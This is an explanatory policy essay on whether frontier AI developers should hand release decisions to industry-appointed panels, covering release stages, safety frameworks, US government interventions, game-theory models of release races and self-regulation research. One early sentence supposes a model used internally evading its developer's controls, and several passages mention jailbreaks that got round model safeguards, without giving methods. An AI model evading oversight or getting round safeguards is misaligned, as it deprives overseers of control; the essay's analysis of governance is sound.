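# Industry-appointed expert panels and the release of frontier AI models

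## Who decides on releasing a frontier model, and what a panel would take over

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in building such models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build them too. The release decision is the choice of whether to make a new model available outside the company, when, to whom and with what safeguards. This decision is hard because the same ability can often be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it.

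In 2026, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a frontier model. One proposal is for them to hand all or part of that decision to a panel of experts whom the industry appoints and pays.

### A release is a series of choices

Developers usually release a frontier model in stages, starting with their own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes three stages: research, when the company keeps the model in a sealed-off computing environment; internal deployment, when employees use it under close monitoring; and external deployment to customers. Internal use already carries risk, because a model used inside the company could evade its developer's controls.

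After the staff, selected partners get access to a model, and then perhaps the public does. Anthropic disclosed a model named Mythos on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) recounts. On 9 June the company released a successor in two forms that run on the same underlying model. A small number of partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work, while Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went to everyone. A panel could not have given a single answer on whether "the model" was safe to release, because the answer depended on the safeguards and the users.

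The widest form of release is to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The Chinese lab Z.ai did this with its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June 2026, as Lawfare reported. Open weights are the only form of access that a developer cannot take back. A company that serves a model through its own accounts can cut off access within hours. Once people have downloaded the weights, a panel that discovers a problem can no longer reverse the release.

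The series also begins before any of these releases. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that an unreleased model, Astra, might already have reached the company's most serious level of cyber capability. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. By that standard, a panel with power only over public launches would become involved late.

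### The steps before a launch

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company previewed on 26 June 2026, is an example of how a frontier model is released. OpenAI works from two safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards before release. The current version of its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, documents how the company meets Californian and European law. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

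The work starts with capability tests. Automated evaluations measure whether the model can do tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, and experts follow up where the results look worrying. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, on the code of the browsers Chromium and Firefox. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own. Such a result shows the least that a model can do, since better tools or prompting may draw out more after release. OpenAI says it reads its tests this way.

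OpenAI then compares the test results with the two thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, High and Critical. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. It judged that Sol did not cross the Critical threshold for cyber. OpenAI describes the comparison as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold merely because it could not rule that out. Two competent groups could disagree about the same test results, which is much of the reason for asking who should make the judgment.

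OpenAI then chooses safeguards to match the model's capabilities. It trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests and added classifiers, automated systems that check the output as the model writes it and can halt it. It also reviews accounts that trigger repeated alarms. To test these safeguards, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

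In the internal review that follows, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a deployment needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the result. They must judge whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is acceptable. OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures bring any unacceptable risk down. When it judges the risk acceptable, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail.

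Outside testing has no fixed place in this order. Outside specialists attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards before and during its preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, and several other developers joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. All of this is voluntary. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside input, and those who give it have no vote. Anthropic has gone a little further. It announced that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees within its governance, can request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

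So OpenAI ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results against thresholds it had written, chose the safeguards and signed off. It deferred to someone else only on the launch itself. OpenAI had planned open access but began with a preview for around 20 companies at the government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

### The US government's part

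President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The 30 days therefore count back from the first partner release, which may come well before the public launch. Tech Policy Press reported that a draft from May had allowed 90 days.

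The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to a commentary in Just Security, it could hardly have done so, because a compulsory permit would require either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government stopped a release anyway, using export controls. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that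 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

OpenAI called its limited preview of GPT-5.6 a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had received only a request, whereas Anthropic had an order to obey. But the request came two weeks after the order, which made it hard to refuse. On 8 July the administration reportedly told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. One order and one request, both prompted by cyber capabilities, are limited evidence for that conclusion, but the government has not published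 the rules that would settle the matter. It reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret, which *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticised at the time.

A panel's approval would not have kept Fable 5 online in June, because the government acted on a finding that emerged after launch. It also acted without a published test for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify intervention. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the result "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

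### What developers could hand over

A developer can delegate more or less of the release decision to a panel. The table lists the main degrees of delegation and, for each, what happens if the panel objects or has not decided by the planned launch date.

| Form of delegation | If the panel objects | If the panel has not decided |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The developer may launch anyway | The developer may launch |
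| Advice with a duty to reply | The developer may launch, but must give its reasons | Depends on whether the developer agreed to wait |
| Delay | The developer must wait for a set period or a further review | The developer may launch |
| Veto | The developer may not launch | The developer may launch |
| Required pass | The developer may not launch | The developer may not launch |

A panel is advisory if it only gives advice, whether or not the developer must reply. It is binding if the developer has agreed in advance to obey its refusal, as with a veto or a required pass. These two arrangements work almost identically when the panel has plenty of time, but they differ when it is short of time, information or members. An overworked panel with a veto lets models through, while one whose pass is required holds them up, including safe ones, which gives the developer a strong motive to provide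 what the panel needs.

A developer can also delegate some questions and keep others. It might let a panel write the thresholds and then apply them itself, or the reverse. It might ask the panel to judge only whether the tests were good enough, or only whether the safeguards match the risk. It also has to say which kinds of access the panel covers. For example, it could require the panel's approval to publish weights but only seek its advice on internal use. That would be coherent, because publishing weights is the only kind of access a developer can't withdraw.

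Panels also differ in whose models they cover. A company panel reviews only the models of the developer that set it up. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, is staffed internally and has an advisory role. An industry-wide body is one that several developers found and fund to review all their models or set rules for them. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, still a plan in 2026, would be one. A company panel can learn one firm's systems in depth, while an industry-wide body sees several firms' models and can hold them all to the same standard. A cautious developer then loses less ground to a hasty competitor, provided that the competitor has joined.

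Three other kinds of institution do work that overlaps with a panel's. An outside evaluator tests a model and reports the results. An auditor checks whether a developer followed a set of rules, either its own or someone else's. A regulator has legal power over companies, whether or not they agreed to it. A panel judges whether the evidence, some of it from evaluators and auditors, justifies a release, and it has only the authority that developers have agreed to give it. The return of Fable 5 shows how evaluation and the decision to release can be separate even within one government department. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong, but lifting the controls required a decision by the Secretary of Commerce.

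The heads of the three leading developers disagree about which of these institutions should make the final decision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that can block a release. Only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would give the central role to an industry body. He prefers a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would begin as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling in the market. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries.

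### A checklist for designing a panel

The most systematic list of choices facing anyone who sets up such a panel comes from Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*. By an ethics board they mean a collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, and they ask how one could reduce large-scale harm from AI. They put five questions:

1. What responsibilities should the board have? Overseeing releases is one of six they consider, alongside such tasks as advising the directors and protecting whistleblowers. A board could write a general release strategy, for instance to release a small version first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse appears, or it could review each model.
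2. What should its legal structure be? A board inside the company gets information more easily, but management can dissolve it. A separate legal entity, tied to the company by contract, is more independent and takes longer to learn how the company really works.
3. Who should sit on it? This covers who appoints the first members and their successors, how members leave, how many there are, what they know, how many hours they work and whether they receive pay.
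4. How should it decide, and do its decisions bind? Voting majorities, the minimum attendance for a valid vote and the right to call an urgent meeting belong here, as does any power of the company to override the board.
5. What resources does it need? The board needs money, information and access to outside experts, and in each case it matters whether the company controls the supply.

The answers depend on one another. A binding vote is worth little if members meet only twice a year and see only what management sends them. Schuett and colleagues also warn that apparent formalities can determine how a board behaves. If the required majority is too high, for example, the board tends towards inaction. Inaction permits a launch if the developer has promised the board only a veto, but stops it if the developer has promised not to launch without the board's approval.

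The 2023 paper mainly considers a single company's board, though it notes that a separate entity could contract with several companies and build up expertise that way. Its list therefore doesn't cover how competing developers would share the costs and votes, or what happens if one of them stays out. The paper also leaves open who should oversee a board that has acquired real power. It suggests a central organisation to monitor the various boards, but doesn't develop the idea.

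## Whether to hand the decision to an industry panel

A developer that hands its release decision to a panel gives up the freedom to launch when it likes. The main reason to do so is that competition can push a developer to launch before it has done all the testing it wants, because it expects its rivals to launch. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that invests more in safety releases later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for the computing power behind its next model. Thomas gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and said it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

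### A release game with two companies

A small game with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Companies A and B have each finished a model and can either release it now or wait three months for further tests. If they release at the same time, whether early or late, each earns 10 from sales. If only one releases early, it takes half of the other's sales, so it earns 15 and the other earns 5. An early release may also cause an accident, which would hurt both companies through lost public trust and emergency restrictions. Suppose each early release costs each company 2 on average. The table gives the results after these losses.

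| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 13 |
| A releases early | A gets 13, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B waits, A gets 13 by releasing early and 10 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 6 by also releasing early and 3 by waiting. Whatever B does, A gains 3 by releasing early, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release early and get 6 each, although they would each get 10 if both waited.

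The dilemma depends on how much of the harm falls on the companies themselves. If each early release caused each company a loss of more than 5, both would wait without any agreement. If it caused them no loss, they would gain nothing from joint delay, even if an accident hurt many people outside the industry. Developers therefore have a reason to set up a shared panel only when their losses fall between these two levels, and they will judge its value by those losses.

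Now suppose A and B can sign an agreement not to release a model without a pass from a shared panel, which requires the three months of tests. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, in which case each gets 10. If either refuses, each gets 6, as before. Signing can't hurt either of them and may gain each 4, so both sign. A could still gain 3 by breaking the agreement afterwards, so the penalty for a breach has to be more than 3. If A had to forfeit a deposit of 4, for example, it would get 9 by rushing while B waits, which is less than the 10 it gets by keeping the agreement.

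An advisory panel does not change the payoffs in the table. It can recommend that both companies wait, but they already knew that joint delay was better, and each still gains 3 by ignoring the advice. Publishing the advice might help if customers or investors punished a company for defying it, but only if the company lost more than 3 as a result. Advice can also matter if it contains new information. If the panel discovers that each early release would harm each company by 6 rather than 2, both will wait out of self-interest.

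David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, answered the competition argument in September 2026. He argued that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). In the game, he is right that A can wait, and also that A and B can sign a contract without a new law. But if A waits without a commitment from B to do the same, A gets 3 while B gets 13.

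### When a third company stays outside

With a third company, C, that is as strong as the other two, each company earns 10 from sales if all three release at the same time, and each early release still costs every company 2. If C refuses to join the panel and releases early while A and B wait, it takes 5 in sales from each of them, so A and B end up with 3 each and C with 18. If A and B abandoned their agreement, all three would release early and get 4 each. That is a poor result for everyone, but A and B prefer it to 3, so they leave the panel.

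If C is weaker and can take only 3 from each company that waits, A and B will still keep the agreement, because they get 5 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. C has no reason to join, since it gets 14 outside the agreement and would get 10 inside. A and B could threaten to dissolve the panel unless C signs, but C knows that they would lose by doing so. A strong C is easier to recruit because it knows that the agreement will collapse without it, which would leave it with 4 instead of the 10 it would get by joining.

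This reasoning assumes that C loses as much from accidents as the others and wants the same sales. A laboratory backed by a government, or one that gives its model away, may not fit that description. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry needs to slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026). The same article warns that businesses will keep exploring open-weight models, mostly Chinese, even if these four companies slow down. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that one outsider, the Chinese company Moonshot, released a model in July, Kimi K3, that almost equalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

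A government could change C's calculation by requiring the panel's approval for any model sold in its market. Kahn points out that an American rule of this kind would cover foreign vendors who want American users. It would not apply to a model that another state builds for its own military.

### Knowledge, speed and a single standard

Supporters of delegation also argue that only the industry has the expertise and access needed to review a model. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and outsiders can examine an unreleased model only with its developer's permission. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* calls private-sector participation indispensable for this reason, though it rejects relying on private governance alone.

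Companies have some record of using expert review well. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). DeepMind consulted more than thirty outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, and their advice shaped the release. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Judging particular uses is easier than judging everything a frontier model might do, but Microsoft's process shows that a company can review many cases and sometimes turn business away.

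Developers can give outsiders access to their models, and they have begun to. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four laboratories. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators the same access employees have. The need for expertise is therefore a good reason to put experts with deep access on a panel, but not to let the developers pick them.

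Speed is another advantage of private bodies. Frontier AI "moves on a different clock than conventional federal rulemaking", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), and a private body can replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature. But it can loosen a test just as quickly. Anthropic, for example, dropped its guarantee without needing anyone's vote. Government can also act fast, as when the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within days in June. Private bodies have a clearer advantage in keeping technical tests up to date.

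A shared body could also give developers one standard in place of several. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, describes a growing patchwork of state rules alongside a federal policy that changes with each administration. It predicts that self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that make and enforce rules for their members, will become a main form of American AI governance in the near term. But until lawmakers accept a private standard, it only adds another set of rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, and a panel's approval does not exempt them from either duty. Also, if every developer relies on the same test, a flaw in that test affects all of their models.

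### Shelter from political pressure

The newest argument for a private panel arose from *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the president may fire a federal trade commissioner despite a law limiting such removals. Lawfare concluded that this rules out a popular proposal for governing AI, an independent agency whose commissioners the president cannot remove at will. Gadinis argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so a president could fire any official with the power to block a model. He therefore proposes that a private body write the standard and independent auditors check that each developer meets it.

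The recent history of CAISI, the government's testing centre, supports his worry. In April 2026 the administration hired Colin Burns to lead it and removed him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). He gave no public reason. Arvind Raman, who directs the centre's parent institute, also became the centre's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

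In June the administration also reportedly asked the centre to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some observers thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, but critics feared those ties would alter or mute its findings. The reporting shows political control over the centre's leadership and publications but describes no case of an altered test result.

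A private panel would escape only some of this pressure. The president could not dismiss its members, but the government could still pressure the developer, as it did when it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Public supervision would also expose the panel to politics. Gadinis notes that the Treasury's version of an industry body would report to a Treasury official whom the president can fire. Giving a panel state power makes it vulnerable to state pressure, but without that power it cannot bind companies that decline to join. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* goes further and calls agency independence "always partly an illusion", since commissioners who defied a president always suffered for it. It recommends shielding only the fact-finding from politics. On that view, a panel could independently determine what a model can do,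 while politicians openly decide how much risk to accept.

Gadinis's own proposal is also a poor argument for letting the industry appoint the panel. His model is international accounting, where the profession set up a standards committee in 1973 and ran it like a club for a quarter of a century. America's securities regulator then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto, but only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The industry still helped to pay for the board, but it no longer controlled the people who wrote the rules, and a government agency had to press for that change.

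### Who chooses the judges, and who bears the risk

Opponents of delegation argue that if developers appoint and pay a panel's members, the members owe their seats to companies that profit from launches. Even without corruption, developers can choose people who already tend to agree with them. Regulatory capture normally means that an industry gradually wins over its overseers, but Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks that the big AI companies can skip this step because they are themselves the source of the rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI and that the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. Critics make the same complaint about an older body, the brokers' self-regulator FINRA.

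The best reply is that payment can be separated from appointment, as it was in accounting. Developers could fund a panel through a foundation and let others choose its members. That would answer much of the objection, but the panel could then hardly be called "industry-appointed". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the safety nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn in July that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start, but that he also wanted independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules.

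Separate appointments would not answer a deeper objection, that the panel lacks the authority to decide. A cyberattack with a frontier model could hurt people who never bought the product or agreed to its terms. Experts can estimate how likely such harm is, but their expertise gives them no right to decide how much of it other people should accept. Fathom calls this a democratic deficit that only government can address. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society and the people whom AI affects to help make the rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI laboratories must make decisions in the public interest.

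Supporters can answer that the developer already accepts these risks alone on the public's behalf. A panel that can only refuse a launch never permits anything the developer could not have done without it, so the public gains if the panel refuses even one dangerous model. Congress could also supply the missing mandate by authorising a self-regulatory organisation, as the Council on Foreign Relations article proposes. The first answer holds if the developer would otherwise decide alone, but not if the panel takes the place of a law that would otherwise have passed.

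### How a private scheme can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when voluntary restraint keeps a law from being passed. In their three-stage model, firms first choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules. If they do, the firms lobby against them and the government sets a rule. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

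The public stays out of politics when V is at least W − f, where V is what the voluntary scheme is worth to the public, W is what the public would have after a political fight, minus its spending on lobbying, and f is the fixed cost of getting organised. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, lobbying for it costs 1 and getting organised costs 3. Then W is 9, and a scheme worth 6 seems to be enough to prevent the fight. The firms then face less restraint than the law would have imposed.

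How much restraint firms offer depends on what it costs the public to organise. If the cost is very high, nobody will campaign for a law, so the firms offer nothing. If it is very low, the firms may find it too expensive to dissuade the public from campaigning, and may prefer to risk a law. Maxwell and colleagues show that firms can prevent a law over a wider range of costs when they act together, because a firm acting alone is tempted to leave the restraint to the others. An industry-wide panel would give AI developers a way to act together, but antitrust law might be an obstacle. Maxwell and colleagues believed that American law let firms coordinate on cutting pollution, but it forbids them to collude to restrict sales, and a joint delay of launches somewhat resembles both.

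The public can gain from being kept out of the fight. In the model, the voluntary cuts remain in force if the public decides to fight after all, and any law adds to them, so the public would have more after a fight. If W rises from 9 to 10 in the example, the firms must offer 7, which is more than the 6 the public would have netted by fighting firms that had done nothing. The result holds if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. The gain is also measured against a low baseline, since lobbying in the model already produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and the voluntary scheme may be weaker still.

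The model assumes that firms cannot reverse voluntary restraint, such as a cleaner technology built into a factory. This assumption fits AI badly, because a developer can usually dissolve its panel or withdraw from a shared one. If it does so after the chance to pass a law has gone, the public is left with neither the law nor the panel. Anthropic's dropped guarantee shows that developers do withdraw safety commitments under competitive pressure.

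The evidence from pollution supports part of the theory. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them. Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases, relative to industrial output, in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the idea that firms restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it does not show that their restraint stopped any law from passing.

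*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested that step more directly, in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less eager for strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less in two experiments with over 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts on an insecticide that harms bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. It made participants more inclined to think that the problem was already being fixed, which lowered support, but also that Walmart would not oppose a rule, which raised it.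 Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample, but support fell by less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information.

A panel therefore seems unlikely to make voters lose interest in regulating AI. Officials are a greater worry, since Kim and colleagues did not retest them. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reported. Wheeler writes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) holds that self-regulation needs the backing of binding enforcement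 or federal oversight.

The plan for a private industry-wide body, by contrast, came after a government effort had stalled. Stan reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, and turned to a purely private one after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. It is still unclear whether the private body now makes a law less likely. Bengio's demand for a roadmap to mandatory rules makes the most sense here, because a commitment made at the outset is harder to forget later.

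### Blurred responsibility

After a harmful release, the developer could say that independent experts had approved the model, and the panel could say that it had judged only the evidence the developer supplied. Because each could expect to have a partial excuse, each might take less care. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said that it is up to developers to make sure their technology is safe. He also called the fears about AI a growing panic, but one can disagree with that and still see the advantage of having one party to blame.

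A well-drafted agreement can avoid most of this problem. If the panel may refuse a launch but never order one, the developer still makes the final choice to go ahead, and the agreement can say so. A contract between the two does not cancel what the developer owes to people it harms, though a court might treat the panel's approval as a sign of reasonable care. The panel can also publish its reasons, which would give outsiders more information than they have when a few executives decide in private.

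### Rivals and open weights

The companies that set up an industry body will probably write its first rules, and they know which costs they can afford. A company with billions in revenue can pay for a $10 million review, but a start-up may not be able to. Some requirements would shut out open-weight developers however much they could spend. For example, developers who publish a model's weights could not comply with a rule that required them to monitor all users and cut off those who misuse the model.

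In July 2026, according to Kahn, Sacks said that the idea of a self-regulatory body had merit and was better than having the government try to regulate frontier AI directly. He has also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture with his plan for a federal agency. The two positions are compatible if his objection is to government power over launches. But the body that Hassabis proposes could eventually control access to the American market too, and a rival it kept out would care little whether an agency or a group of its competitors had made the decision.

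As long as membership is voluntary, an industry panel cannot keep anyone out of the market, and a high capability threshold would exempt most small developers. Stricter rules for open-weight models do not prove capture, because nobody can recall a published model. There is more reason to suspect capture when a rule has little to do with risk, such as one that exempts an incumbent's model but covers a rival's with the same abilities and safeguards.

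### Company panels and industry-wide bodies

Two of the arguments for delegation apply only to an industry-wide body. A single company's panel cannot end a race, because it doesn't bind the competitor. In the two-company game, a binding panel at A alone would leave A with 3 and B with 13, so A would probably keep its panel advisory or override it when a rival launches. A company panel also cannot give the industry a common standard. An industry-wide body could do both if its verdicts were binding and the strongest outsiders joined.

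The same reach makes an industry-wide body more dangerous than one company's panel. Only a body with power over several companies can raise barriers to rivals. An industry-wide body is also more likely to forestall a law, because firms can do so in a wider range of circumstances when they act together, and Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when a whole industry took part. One company's panel gives legislators little reason to leave the other companies unregulated.

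The remaining arguments apply to both kinds of panel, but not equally. Expertise and speed slightly favour a company panel, because it deals with only one developer and can change a test without consulting competitors. Neither kind is well protected from political pressure, and a company panel is less so, because its only protection is a developer that the government can contact directly. The objection that those who profit choose the judges is also stronger against a company panel, because a single company controls every seat. An industry-wide panel makes it easier to obscure who is responsible, because its approval looks more independent and is therefore a better excuse. Neither kind has the public's authority to accept risks on its behalf, and only legislation could grant that authority.

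## Deciding how much power the panel has

A developer that sets up a panel must state in writing what happens when the panel objects. Under the large developers' published frameworks, executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI has gone furthest towards a binding check, because a committee of its parent's board can halt a launch. Most of the bodies in these frameworks consist of company staff or directors, unlike the outside expert panels that supporters of delegation have in mind. They still show that a body's influence depends heavily on the exact wording of its powers and on who sees a model early enough to use them.

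### OpenAI's advisers, executives and directors

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend a planned launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects this advice. That person can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The launch can therefore go ahead even if the group objects or hasn't finished its review.

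The group has firmer powers over the evidence. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it can ask for deeper testing when quick automated tests give worrying results. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so they can sometimes find out that leadership has overruled the group, even if the public can't. But leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the framework did not name the members.

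The directors have the power to stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes. In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The strength of this power depends on how long the delay can last. Suppose that each week of waiting costs a developer $3 million in sales and that the safeguard the committee wants costs $10 million. If the committee can impose a delay of only two weeks, the developer waits, loses $6 million, and launches without the safeguard. If the delay lasts until the safeguard is in place, waiting costs more than the safeguard by the end of the fourth week. OpenAI announced that its committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed, which is a veto in practice.

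The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the change, and OpenAI made written commitments to both. Under Delaware's statement of no objection, the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its information.

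Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They mainly make those powers harder to remove. OpenAI's directors could previously have rewritten the committee's role among themselves, but now they would have to break commitments to two state attorneys general. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company. It has since added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at CAISI, the government's testing centre. He will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

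OpenAI's working procedures are vaguer than the Delaware text. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still refers readers to that passage for details of how the company governs launches. The passage sets no deadline for giving the committee the file on a new model. If the committee hears about a launch the evening before, it can in theory halt it, but it would have to decide without having studied the evidence.

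The advisers depend on others for that evidence too. Staff compile the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group reviews. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. If the capacity to investigate did shrink, the group's advice would be worth less even though its formal powers would not change.

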